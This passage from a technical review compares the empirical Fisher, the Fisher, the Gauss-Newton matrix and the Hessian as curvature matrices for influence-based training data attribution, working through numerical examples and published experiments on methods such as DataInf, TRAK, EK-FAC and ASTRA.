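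Statisticians already use both matrices together in the Takeuchi information criterion, which estimates the difference between a model's test and training loss as the trace of H⁻¹EF (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by N. If EF equalled H, the trace would be the number of parameters. In the four-point regression, the trace is 13.5/2.5 = 5.4, although there is only one parameter.

Thomas and colleagues computed both matrices on test data and found that this criterion predicted the gap between test and training loss well across their networks. The trace of H alone was much more weakly related to the gap. Replacing H with F in the criterion hardly affected its accuracy, which suggests that F was a good substitute for H as a measure of curvature in these networks. EF added information about noise that H did not contain.

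#### Similar directions, different eigenvalues

EF and H can still resemble each other. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) claims that gradient noise is approximately proportional to the Hessian and reports a Pearson correlation of up to 0.999 between their entries in pretrained networks. But a high correlation does not establish proportionality. For example, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.993 with their own 1.4th powers.

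Zhang and colleagues dispute the proportionality. They derive an approximation in which gradient noise depends on the average of the squared Hessians of individual examples, whereas H is the average of the Hessians themselves. Squaring gives more weight to examples with high curvature. In single fully connected layers, they found that the noise along the 1,000 leading eigenvectors of H was roughly proportional to the corresponding eigenvalues raised to a power between 1 and 2.

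For squared error the power was close to 1, as we would expect if the squared residuals were unrelated to the Jacobians, because EF would then be G times the average squared residual. For cross-entropy the power reached about 1.4. At that power, two directions whose Hessian eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100 would differ in noise by a factor of about 630. EF would rank the directions correctly but exaggerate the differences between them.

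The eigenvectors also matched only approximately. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the noise linked different eigenvectors of H, on a scale where 0 means no link. The average was 0.066 for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the noise matrix. By a more standard measure, the mismatch was sometimes larger than after the random rotation, which they attribute to the measure's extra weight on a few high-curvature directions.

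These findings support using EF to identify many of the directions in which the loss curves steeply, but not using its eigenvalues as measures of curvature. The power also varied between layers, so a single correction would not work for the whole network.

### An attempt to repair EF

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, traced much of EF's poor performance to how it treats well-fitted examples. An EF step lowers every example's loss by the same amount, to first order, when there are more parameters than examples, the training gradients are linearly independent and there is almost no damping. A well-fitted example has a small gradient, so lowering its loss by that amount takes a large movement along its gradient. Well-fitted examples therefore dominate the step.

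Their improved empirical Fisher (iEF) divides each example's outer product by the squared length of its output gradient dᵢ. Up to an overall constant, the matrix is

iEF = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ/‖dᵢ‖².

For squared error with one output, dividing each example's term in the empirical Fisher (EF) by its squared residual rᵢ² recovers the Gauss-Newton matrix G exactly. In the two-parameter network, EF has eigenvalue 18 along (1, 1) when the residual is −3, and dividing by 9 gives the correct value of 2.

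iEF only partly fixes the problem for classification. In a two-class model with a single output, each example contributes JᵀJ to iEF but δ(1 − δ)JᵀJ to G. At δ = 0.01, the contribution is about 100 times too large in iEF and about 100 times too small in EF. The table shows how a step with each matrix would change the losses of two such examples, under the same assumptions as before and with a step size of 1.

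| Error δ | Fall in loss, F | Fall in loss, EF | Fall in loss, iEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |

EF gives far too much weight to the well-fitted example, while iEF gives it too little, which does less harm in optimization. Wu and colleagues score an update v by √(vᵀFv)/|vᵀ∇L|, which does not depend on the update's length and is lowest for the natural gradient. In this case, iEF's score is within 0.5% of the minimum, while EF's is about five times the minimum.

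They tested the matrices on 15 fine-tuning tasks, using the language model T5 and a vision transformer. They trained a small set of added parameters with either prompt tuning or LoRA. For most of training on most tasks, EF approximated the natural gradient worse than the ordinary gradient did. An estimate of F from one sampled label per example did better than EF, and iEF did better still. The table gives average test scores for optimizers based on each matrix. The last column gives scores for a tuned standard optimizer, Adafactor for prompt tuning and AdamW for LoRA.

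| Task | SGD | EF | Sampled F | iEF | Standard optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, prompt tuning | 67.4 | 48.1 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 77.1 |
| T5, LoRA | 77.3 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Vision transformer, LoRA | 91.3 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

These results show that EF's problems extend beyond linear models. But the comparison uses almost no damping and estimates each matrix from a small batch, conditions that also hurt the sampled Fisher. With well-chosen damping, EF could approximate the natural gradient better than SGD did, and the sampled Fisher could match iEF. The best damping for EF and the sampled Fisher changed greatly between tasks and stages of training, while iEF worked well with almost none.

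Wu and colleagues also report that, in preliminary tests, iEF improved an EF-based version of K-FAC. All this evidence concerns the direction of training updates. An influence calculation also depends on the relative size of each example's contribution to the curvature, which iEF does not reproduce for classifiers.

### When is EF cheaper to compute?

Kunstner and colleagues recommend F over EF for measuring curvature in virtually all cases, because estimating F with one sampled label per example takes no more computation than EF. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) agrees that EF is more efficient only when the estimate of F draws more than one label per example, and warns that the two matrices differ.

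That comparison assumes that we start without any gradients. Martens notes that EF takes almost no extra computation if we are already computing the training gradients. An influence calculation needs those gradients anyway, whereas estimating F requires another backward pass for each example, with a sampled label. EF also works with losses that do not correspond to a probability distribution.

Other uses of the empirical Fisher do not need an accurate curvature matrix. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) observes that it remains popular for measuring how important each parameter is, despite criticism of its use in natural gradient descent. Its diagonal is the average of the squared gradients. Optimizers such as Adam already store a running average of a similar quantity, which researchers can reuse after training without computing more gradients.

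## What does the empirical Fisher do to influence scores?

Compared with the Fisher F, the empirical Fisher (EF) lowers the influence scores of badly fitted training examples relative to well-fitted ones. This happens because each example's gradient g enters its own score twice, once directly and once through the inverse of the EF. A large gradient adds curvature to the EF in its own direction, which partly cancels the gradient's direct effect on the score. We can derive the size of this reduction in simple cases, but few experiments test it directly.

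The usual criticism of EF comes from optimization, and only part of it applies to influence scores. An optimizer needs the right step length, so a matrix that is a hundred times too small is a serious problem. But multiplying both the matrix and the damping λ by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking of training examples. Errors in the relative sizes of the eigenvalues still matter, because they can reorder the scores. An example's weight in the matrix also matters more in attribution than in optimization, because the inverse multiplies that example's gradient rather than the average gradient.

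### How much weight each example gets

In a two-class model with a single output, let p be the predicted probability of class 1 and t the label. An example with Jacobian J contributes p(1 − p)JᵀJ to F and (p − t)²JᵀJ to EF. For an example with label 1, the weights on JᵀJ are as follows.

| p | Weight in F | Weight in EF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
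| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

F gives a confident prediction the same small weight whether it is right or wrong. EF weights the confident mistake in the last row 9,801 times as heavily as the confident correct prediction in the first. Mislabelled examples often fall in the lower rows, because the model has learned from other examples to predict a class other than their label.

To see how the weights affect scores, suppose two training examples have label 1, and each acts on its own parameter with a Jacobian of 1. The model gives label 1 a probability of 0.1 on example A and 0.99 on example B. The query's loss has a gradient of size 1 along each parameter. The table shows the size of the estimated change in the query's loss from removing each example.

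| λ | A, using F | B, using F | A, using EF | B, using EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |

Without damping, EF reverses F's ranking. F gives A, the badly fitted example, ten times the influence of the other example, while EF gives A about one-ninetieth of the other's influence. At λ = 0.005, EF gives the two almost equal influence. At λ = 0.5, damping dominates and both matrices give A much more influence than the other example.

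The two-parameter network u = ab behaves similarly under squared error. At a = b = 1 and λ = 0.1, we can change the residual from −3 to −0.1 by changing the target from 4 to 1.1. The predicted rates of change of the point's own loss are then:

| Residual | Using G | Using EF |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −8.57 | −0.99 |
| −0.1 | −0.0095 | −0.167 |

With the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G, the rate is 900 times larger for the badly fitted target than for the well-fitted one, but with the empirical Fisher (EF) it is only 6 times larger. As λ shrinks, the EF rate approaches −1 for any nonzero residual, so the score stops depending on how well the model fits the point.

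### Equal self-influence

That last result extends to larger datasets. An example's self-influence is its influence on its own loss, −gᵀ(EF + λI)⁻¹g. Bae and colleagues used self-influence scores to find mislabelled digits, since removing a mislabelled example from training should considerably raise the loss on its wrong label.

Let S be the matrix whose columns are the N training gradients, so that EF = SSᵀ/N, and let K = SᵀS contain the dot products between those gradients. For any λ > 0,

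Sᵀ(EF + λI)⁻¹S = N K(K + NλI)⁻¹.

The entry in row i and column j is the influence of example i on example j's loss, without the minus sign. If the training gradients are linearly independent, K is invertible, and the right-hand side approaches N times the identity as λ approaches zero. Every example then has a self-influence of −N. The formula predicts that removing any example raises its own loss by 1, whether the model fits it well or badly, and doesn't change the loss on any other training example. For the same reason, an undamped EF step in optimization lowers every example's loss by the same amount.

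The per-example gradients can be linearly independent only if the model has at least as many parameters as there are training examples. They are not independent at an exact minimum of the training loss, where they add up to zero. If that is the only dependence among them, each self-influence is −(N − 1) instead of −N, so the self-influences are still all equal.

F does not have this problem. If the Jacobians of a two-class model are linearly independent, the predicted rise in an example's own loss is (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability of its actual label. The rise is about 0.01 when q = 0.99 and 9 when q = 0.1.

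### Leverage

In linear regression, the leverage of a point measures how strongly its own target affects its fitted value. It is the quantity vᵢ from Cook's correction in the first section. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and a leverage of 1 means the model can fit the point exactly regardless of the others.

Without damping, dividing the size of an example's self-influence under EF by N gives the example's leverage in a regression with the training gradients as inputs. These leverages add up to the rank of EF. When there are enough parameters to make the gradients linearly independent, every leverage is 1.

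For least squares, the self-influence under G is instead rᵢ²vᵢ, where rᵢ is the residual, so a point needs both a large residual and high leverage to have a large self-influence. Under EF, the residual only rescales the point's input, so it cannot raise the score above 1.

The four-point regression has one parameter, so its gradients of 1, 1, 4 and −6 are far from independent. The Hessian gives predicted rises in each point's own loss of 0.1, 0.1, 1.6 and 3.6, while EF gives 0.019, 0.019, 0.30 and 0.67. With one parameter, EF is a single number, so it can only get the scale of the scores wrong. Here it makes every value smaller by a factor of 5.4 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

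### When does the muting matter?

For a more general result, compute an example's self-influence using an EF that leaves out its own gradient, and call the size of that score s. Putting the gradient back changes the score to

s/(1 + s/N).

The example's influence on every query is divided by the same factor, 1 + s/N. With N = 50,000 and s = 500, the reduction is about 1%, and when s = N it is one half. So the influence of a single mislabelled example in a large dataset may hardly change, unless few other examples contribute curvature in its direction.

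Scores shrink more for groups of similar mistakes. If k examples have the same gradient, together they divide each of their scores by 1 + ks/N, where s now comes from a matrix that leaves out the whole group. With k = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, each score falls by half. One annotator who repeatedly mislabels the same kind of image could produce such a group. F also includes these examples, but if the model gives their labels a probability of 0.1, their weight in F is a ninth of their weight in EF.

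Damping restores some of the differences between examples. If all the training gradients are perpendicular and an example's gradient has squared length c, the predicted rise in its own loss is c/(c + Nλ). The predicted rise is near 1 when c is much larger than Nλ and roughly proportional to c when c is much smaller.

A common rule sets λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adopts this rule from Grosse and colleagues. With perpendicular gradients and as many parameters as examples, the predicted rise is 0.91 for a gradient of average squared length and 0.99 for one with ten times that squared length. This much damping can make EF invertible while leaving most of the muting in place.

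### Which matrix do current methods compute?

The names that papers give these matrices are unreliable, so it is safer to read the formulas. Kwon and colleagues start from the identity that the expected Hessian equals the expected outer product of gradients, and they correctly state that the expectation is over labels from the model. They then replace the Hessian with the average outer product for the actual training labels, which is EF. appliedAI, a German AI organization, calls the same average "the Gauss-Newton matrix" in its summary of the method.

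TRAK uses the gradients of a model output rather than of the loss. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) shows this difference by writing several attribution methods in a common notation. For a classifier, TRAK's output is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the correct class. TRAK randomly projects this output's gradients and sums their outer products to form its matrix, so every example has a weight of 1. G would weight each example by q(1 − q), and EF would weight it by (1 − q)².

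TRAK's matrix therefore differs from both G and EF. For two classes and before projection, it is the improved empirical Fisher of Wu and colleagues, up to a constant. How well the model fits each example still affects that example's score, because the loss gradient contains a separate factor of 1 − q. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) argues instead that single-model TRAK is equivalent to using EF, relying on a temperature parameter added after training. A very high temperature does make the EF weights equal, because it pushes every two-class prediction towards one half, but the weights generally differ at the temperature used in training.

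Li and colleagues attribute the same formula, the damped outer products of projected training gradients, to TRAK, LoGRA and TrackStar, and also use it for LoRIF. The formula leaves out TRAK's distinction between output and loss gradients. It also leaves out the query gradients that, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar includes in its matrix alongside the training gradients.

| Method | Gradients or products used | Resulting matrix |
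|---|---|---|
| DataInf | Loss gradients, actual labels | EF by layer, with an approximate inverse |
| TRAK, classifiers | Projected output gradients | Equal weights; neither G nor EF |
| TRAK, diffusion models | Projected loss gradients, actual noise | Projected EF |
| LoGRA, as Li and colleagues describe it | Projected loss gradients, actual labels | Projected EF by layer |
| LoRIF | Projected and compressed loss gradients, actual labels | Low-rank approximation to projected EF |
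| TrackStar | Compressed gradients of training examples and queries | EF extended to the queries |
| EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues | Loss gradients, sampled labels | Approximation to F, which equals G |
| K-FAC influence for diffusion models | Loss gradients, sampled noise | Approximation to F, which equals G |
| EK-FAC with an iterative solver | Products with G | Damped G |

The diffusion entries follow Mlodozeniec and colleagues. The last row describes *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, which uses EK-FAC only to speed up the solver. Heo and colleagues also start from a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, then apply EK-FAC and low-rank projection to it. So the main division is between projection methods, which mostly reuse training gradients, and EK-FAC methods, which mostly try to approximate G.

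### DataInf's approximate inverse

DataInf needs separate treatment because its approximation changes what EF does. Kwon and colleagues replace the inverse of an average with an average of inverses:

(EF + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each inverse on the right has an explicit formula, so there is no large matrix to invert. Applied to the gradient of example m, the approximation gives

(1/λ)[gₘ − (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ(gᵢᵀgₘ)/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)].

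An example's own term in the sum removes less than 1/N of gₘ, so it barely shrinks the example's score. If all the training gradients are identical, DataInf gives the exact answer. If they are perpendicular to each other, it gives almost exactly gₘ/λ, which ranks examples by the dot product of their gradients with the query's.

Experiments by Wei and colleagues fit this analysis. They compared attribution methods on small networks for tabular data, an image classifier and a text classifier. The cosine similarity between DataInf's scores and plain gradient dot products was typically above 0.95. DataInf's performance on such models is therefore weak evidence of how well a properly inverted EF would do.

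Kwon and colleagues tested how well influence scores detect mislabelled data. They flipped 20% of the training labels in four text-classification datasets, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, with LoRA, and ranked the training examples by their influence on the validation loss. DataInf, which is meant to approximate the exact damped EF, found the flipped labels better than gradient dot products on all four datasets. It did about as well as the exact damped EF, and sometimes better.

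They suggest that the exact calculation might do worse because correctly labelled examples near the boundary between classes can also have a large influence, or because the damping may have been unsuitable. A third possibility is that the exact calculation mutes large gradients, which DataInf largely avoids. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it did not include F.

### The case for the empirical Fisher

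The practical argument for the empirical Fisher (EF) is that attribution needs the actual training gradients anyway. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that one could save these gradients while fitting an EF-based K-FAC and reuse them to compute scores.

EF also reduces the influence of directions that many training examples share. We can see this by rewriting the score as a regression. Choose coefficients cᵢ that minimize

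‖∇f − Σᵢ cᵢgᵢ‖² + Nλ Σᵢ cᵢ².

The coefficient cₘ equals the estimated change in the query's loss when we remove example m. Computing influence with EF therefore amounts to reconstructing the query's gradient from the training gradients, with a penalty on large coefficients. When many examples could supply the same part of the query's gradient, each scores lower than it would alone. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1 and Nλ = 1. If one training example has the same gradient and the rest are perpendicular to it, that example scores 0.5. If 99 examples have that gradient and the rest are perpendicular to it, each of the 99 scores 0.01.

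This is useful when a feature such as a common text format appears in most gradients and would otherwise dominate the scores. F also discounts shared directions, but according to how much they change the model's predictions.

Kwon and colleagues have some evidence that discounting helps. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on math word problems of ten types, with 90 training examples of each type. For each test problem, they calculated what share of the 90 training examples ranked most helpful by their scores were of the same type as the test problem. This share averaged 99.9% with DataInf and 25.8% with gradient dot products. For images in three artistic styles, the averages were 68.7% and 53.3%.

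The large gap on word problems could be consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that DataInf closely resembles gradient dot products. Similar word problems could easily share a large gradient component, and DataInf's correction is strongest when they do. The test measures whether the scores match the type of problem, not necessarily whether they predict the effect of retraining. It also compares EF with using no curvature matrix, so it is not evidence that EF is better than F.

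Li and colleagues provide evidence closer to retraining, using the linear datamodelling score (LDS). On GPT2-small, they kept only the leading directions of the projected EF. Keeping none reduces the method to gradient dot products, while keeping a small fraction brought the LDS close to that of the full matrix. Much of the EF's benefit in that setting therefore seems to come from a few strong directions, which an approximate curvature matrix may identify well enough.

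Some users may want to reduce the effect of large gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues scale each gradient to the same length after applying the curvature matrix, so that outliers do not dominate the rankings. This can improve a search for relevant documents, but it also makes every example's self-influence (its score with itself) equal to 1, whichever matrix they use, so self-influence can no longer help find wrong labels.

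The last argument for EF is that rankings do not depend on its overall scale. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) reports a related result for F rather than EF. In its experiments on photographs of planes and cars, F and the Hessian identified the same influential training images, although their scores differed by up to almost 20% of the largest score.

That result does not cover how EF changes the relative weight of examples. A scale error that is constant within each layer can also affect rankings if it differs between layers. When a method treats each layer separately, an EF that is too large in one layer reduces that layer's contribution to the total score. Setting λ in proportion to the average eigenvalue does not correct this, because λ then grows with the EF and the layer's whole inverse is still scaled down.

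### Direct comparisons with the Fisher

The clearest direct comparison is the earlier one by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, on a diffusion model trained on 5,000 images. With the "expand" version of EK-FAC, where F and EF differ only in the source of the noise targets, F gave a higher LDS, but they describe the difference as relatively small.

One feature of the experiment that limits what it can tell us about EF in general is that EK-FAC changes the matrix. An exact EF built from one gradient per image has a rank of at most 5,000. The "expand" version avoids this limit by treating noise levels, random draws and positions in the image separately. The equal self-influence result depends on the exact matrix and may not hold under such an approximation.

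The model also has no class labels. Each image's contribution averages squared errors over many noise levels and random draws, which probably makes the weights more even than in a classifier with a few confident mistakes. The small gap in LDS therefore does not show that EF is safe for finding mislabelled examples.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared their F-based method with TRAK, which uses EF for diffusion models. TRAK needed more careful tuning of the damping λ and often failed when it was too small, while the F-based method worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value. They then retrained the model without the 2% or 10% of images that each method ranked as most influential. Removing the images chosen by the F-based method changed the loss more. Both results are consistent with the problems of an underdamped EF, although TRAK's random projection could also explain them.

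For classifiers, the nearest evidence comes from TRAK's choice of equal weights. Wei and colleagues report that TRAK's developers found little effect from including the second derivative of the loss, which would restore the weights q(1 − q). This suggests that, at least in those tests, the exact weights may matter less than the gradients' directions. But replacing G's weights with equal ones is a milder change than replacing them with EF's, which are largest for the worst-fitted examples.

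No published attribution experiment on a classifier or a language model appears to have changed only whether the curvature matrix uses sampled or actual labels. The muting of badly fitted examples has therefore been shown mathematically, but its practical importance for these models has not been measured.

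## Does the choice of matrix change how well influence predicts retraining?

The choice matters, at least in small networks. In the most direct test, by Hong and colleagues, influence estimates predicted retraining best when they used the Hessian H or the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G, and did worse as the approximation to H became rougher. H did at least as well as G, which seems to conflict with the usual argument against inverting H. But the test used no damping, which may have hurt G more than H.

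### Five matrices tested on handwritten digits

Hong and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks used tanh activations, so the residual term R was nonzero within layers as well as between them. For each setting, they drew 100 random subsets, each containing half the data, and trained 50 networks on each subset. They calculated the linear datamodelling score (LDS) of influence estimates based on H, G, block-diagonal G (which drops the curvature between layers), EK-FAC and K-FAC.

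They also measured how far each matrix was from H. They multiplied a training gradient v by the approximate inverse and then by H, which would return v if the inverse were exact. The error is the squared length of the difference between the result and v, divided by the squared length of v.

H scored about as well as G or better, followed by block-diagonal G, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Matrices with lower errors had higher scores. Longer training raised the scores and narrowed the gaps between the five methods. Adding layers lowered the scores and increased the errors. Width had a smaller effect.

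### Where the score is lost

Hong and colleagues also calculated how much each of the four replacements contributed to the total drop in LDS from H to K-FAC. They give one figure in percentage points, but each set of figures adds up to 100, so the figures are shares of the total drop. The table's second column gives the share of the curvature error that comes from replacing H with G, and the other columns give shares of the lost LDS. The first five networks had 16 units per layer.

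| Network | Error, H to G | LDS, H to G | LDS, G to block G | LDS, block G to EK-FAC | LDS, EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 10 epochs | 3.5% | 71.6% | 13.1% | −2.3% | 17.6% |
| 8 layers, 100 epochs | 2.6% | 19.4% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% |
| 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 0.04% | 5.2% | 47.0% | 8.7% | 39.2% |
| 1 layer, 100 epochs | 0.11% | 11.7% | 8.8% | 33.8% | 45.6% |
| 4 layers, 100 epochs | 0.17% | 39.7% | 25.0% | 11.7% | 23.6% |
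| 1 layer of 32 units, 100 epochs | 1.3% | 11.8% | 47.3% | 10.0% | 30.9% |
| 1 layer of 64 units, 100 epochs | 3.8% | 18.6% | 25.4% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| 1 layer of 128 units, 100 epochs | 9.2% | 14.5% | 42.8% | 10.5% | 32.2% |

The original numbers for the last three networks have no minus signs, unlike the other losses. Hong and colleagues report that the methods rank in the same order on these networks, so these numbers must also be losses.

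Replacing H with G accounts for most of the lost LDS after 10 epochs but only 5.2% of it after 1,000. This fits the measurements of R, which shrank sharply relative to H during training. These percentages do not show how much LDS was lost in total. The methods' scores had nearly converged by 1,000 epochs, so the total loss was also small by then.

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality. The table supports this only for the error. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC contributes more than half the error in five of the eight networks, but never more than half the lost LDS. It is the largest source of lost LDS in only two networks, while dropping the curvature between layers is the largest source in three.

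The error measure helps explain the mismatch. Suppose an approximation has the same eigenvectors as H but replaces one eigenvalue h with ĥ. The error along that eigenvector is then (h/ĥ − 1)². If h is 1, an estimate of 0.1 gives an error of 81, but an estimate of 10 gives only 0.81. A few directions in which K-FAC greatly underestimates the curvature can therefore dominate the error without affecting the ranking of subsets as much. A small error doesn't guarantee a small loss of LDS either, as the four-layer network shows.

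### Why did the Hessian do so well?

In the earlier comparison by Bae and colleagues, estimates based on G had higher rank correlations with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) than those based on H, but the derivative of the PBRF contains G. Retraining minimizes the ordinary training loss, and the derivative of that minimum contains H. H can therefore be better for predicting retraining even if G is better for predicting the PBRF.

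This explanation works best near a minimum. After 10 epochs, the networks were probably far from one, and H should have had more negative curvature. If H did well only because it had become similar to G, it should have had no advantage at that stage. But replacing H accounted for the largest share of the loss then.

The inversion method could explain part of the result. Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse, which inverts every eigenvalue whose absolute value is above 0.0001 and ignores the rest. They avoided damping because they thought it would affect the matrices differently and make the comparison unfair. The cutoff prevents division by zero, but it doesn't remove negative eigenvalues whose absolute value is above it. In the two-parameter network at a = b = 1, for example, the pseudo-inverse equals the ordinary inverse and still gives the wrong sign.

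We can see how damping might change the comparison by following gradient descent itself. Suppose one example has extra weight ε during J training steps of size η, and the gradients and curvature stay roughly constant. For a gradient component of 1 along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, the extra weight moves the parameters against the gradient by ε times

[1 − (1 − ηh)ᴶ]/h.

If h is close to zero, this response is about ηJ, because the number and size of the steps limit how far the parameters can move. Damping of λ = 1/(ηJ) imposes roughly the same limit. The table compares this response with the estimates from each matrix for ten steps of size 0.1, so 1/(ηJ) is 1. G has an eigenvalue of 0.1 in both directions, but R is positive in one and negative in the other.

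| Curvature | Response after 10 steps | H, no damping | G, no damping | H, λ = 1 | G, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1, G = 0.1 | 0.65 | 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| H = −0.5, G = 0.1 | 1.26 | −2 | 10 | 2 | 0.91 |

Without damping, G overstates the response by a factor of 15 in the first direction and 8 in the second. H is much closer in the first but has the wrong sign in the second. With damping, both matrices come within a factor of 1.6 in both directions. So undamped H could achieve a higher LDS than undamped G if the directions with positive residual curvature affected the score more, and suitable damping could remove that advantage.

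A lack of damping should do the most harm with the 10-epoch network. That network was trained for about 510 steps with batches of 32, and the learning rate fell from 0.03 towards zero, averaging about 0.015. If training used no momentum, the corresponding damping is 1/(0.015 × 510), or about 0.13, compared with about 0.0013 for 1,000 epochs. The cutoff was 0.0001 in both cases. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.00009 would contribute nothing, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.00011 would have its gradient component multiplied by about 9,100. Ten epochs of training would allow a factor of only about 7.6.

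This problem affects H too, but R may move many of G's smallest eigenvalues away from zero. Hong and colleagues did not vary the cutoff or compare it with damping, and say their results may depend on this choice.

Random variation is another possible explanation. Hong and colleagues report that uncertainty was still considerable for short training and for deep networks, and the 71.6% share comes from one of these cases. The share of the LDS loss that came from replacing H with G also varied erratically with depth. It rose from 11.7% with one layer to 39.7% with four, then fell to 19.4% with eight, even though R grew steadily.

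Hong and colleagues caution that the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger models. They tested one small dataset and no convolutional networks or transformers, and they expect R to matter less in very wide networks. Their results show that H can work well in small networks, but not that it would beat a well-damped G in the models people usually study.

### Inverting the same matrix more accurately

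For larger models, the practical question is usually how accurately to invert G. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tests the effect of this accuracy by comparing EK-FAC with ASTRA, the iterative solver that starts from the EK-FAC estimate and corrects it using products with the actual G. Each comparison used the same trained model, layers and damping for both methods, so any difference in LDS comes from the accuracy of the inverse.

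The experiments covered seven combinations of model and data. For each combination, several models were retrained on each of 100 half-sized subsets of the training examples.

| Data | Model | Training examples | Models per subset | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Multilayer perceptron | 896 | 100 | 0.0017 |
| Parkinsons | Multilayer perceptron | 5,280 | 100 | 0.00091 |
| MNIST | Multilayer perceptron | 6,144 | 50 | 0.0052 |
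| FashionMNIST | Multilayer perceptron | 6,144 | 50 | 0.0052 |
| FashionMNIST, 30% of labels random | Multilayer perceptron | 6,144 | 50 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 3,072 | 50 | 0.014 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2 | 4,656 sequences | 10 | 0.011 |

The same 1/(ηJ) rule set the damping λ from the length of training. It comes from SOURCE, an attribution method that follows the training run in segments instead of assuming that the model has reached a minimum. For MNIST, each of three segments had 640 steps and momentum raised the effective step size to about 0.3, so λ was 1/(0.3 × 640), or 0.0052. The network with random labels trained for only three epochs and needed about twenty times as much damping.

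ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its LDS was about 0.5 in many of them, and averaging the influence scores of several independently trained models often raised this to 0.6.

The improvement was largest for ResNet-9, a convolutional network. The average of several ASTRA estimates scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The 0.25 may be for a single model, in which case part of the gap comes from averaging. But EK-FAC could be expected to do badly here because, for convolutional layers, it makes the extra assumptions that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that every position has the same statistics. ASTRA does not rely on these assumptions once it has converged.

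For the multilayer perceptron on FashionMNIST, inverting the matrix more accurately helped much more when combined with averaging across models. The ASTRA paper suggests that randomness in training was the main limitation, so a better inverse for one model could not improve the score much.

ASTRA's developers also tested in which directions the inverse must be accurate. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they reduced the damping to 0.0001 and kept only the part of the solution along eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially, so the low-curvature directions contained much of the useful information.

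This finding is compatible with Li and colleagues' earlier result, which needed only a few leading directions of the projected empirical Fisher. They dropped the curvature of the remaining directions but still let those directions contribute to the scores, whereas the ASTRA experiment removed the directions entirely, as a pseudo-inverse with a cutoff does.

Low-curvature directions also take the longest to compute with an ordinary iterative solver. Stopping the LiSSA series after J terms with step size α is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. The best step size for the ordinary solver on ResNet-9 was 0.01, so stopping after 200 steps would add about 0.5, or 36 times the intended damping of 0.014. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

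This may explain some poor results for influence functions in earlier comparisons. ASTRA's developers report that LiSSA-based estimates sometimes did worse than plain dot products of gradients. If the solver had not converged, such a result could be mistaken for evidence against the curvature matrix. None of the ASTRA experiments inverted H, so they support computing G's inverse accurately but do not show whether G is a better choice than H.

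### Sampling instead of inverting

The local Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues samples parameters near the trained ones instead of inverting a matrix. If the training loss is approximately quadratic near a minimum, the leading term of this estimate is the damped influence formula with H, not G. The sampling uses the actual losses, so the estimate also includes effects of higher-order derivatives. Comparing it with EK-FAC therefore partly compares H with an approximation to G.

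Kreer and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, trained on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. They measured LDS on all 10,000 test images and repeated the experiment five times. The two methods scored about the same. EK-FAC was slightly ahead, within the margin of error, when they attributed predictions to larger sets of training images, and the Bayesian method was slightly ahead for smaller sets. Both beat *TRAK* and gradient dot products, and EK-FAC was about five times faster.

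This near-tie is weak evidence about the matrices because the two methods used very different amounts of damping. EK-FAC's λ was 10⁻⁸, about a million times smaller than the value in ASTRA's ResNet-9 experiment. The Bayesian method gives the average training loss a weight of 200 and adds a penalty of strength 10,000 that holds the samples near the trained parameters. In the leading term, this is equivalent to λ = 50. Directions with curvature well below 50 would then contribute almost as they do in a plain gradient dot product. The model that supplied the influence scores was also trained for longer, with eight epochs against one for the retrained models.

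Kreer and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, on 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text. They then retrained it on 100 subsets, each with about half of the sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
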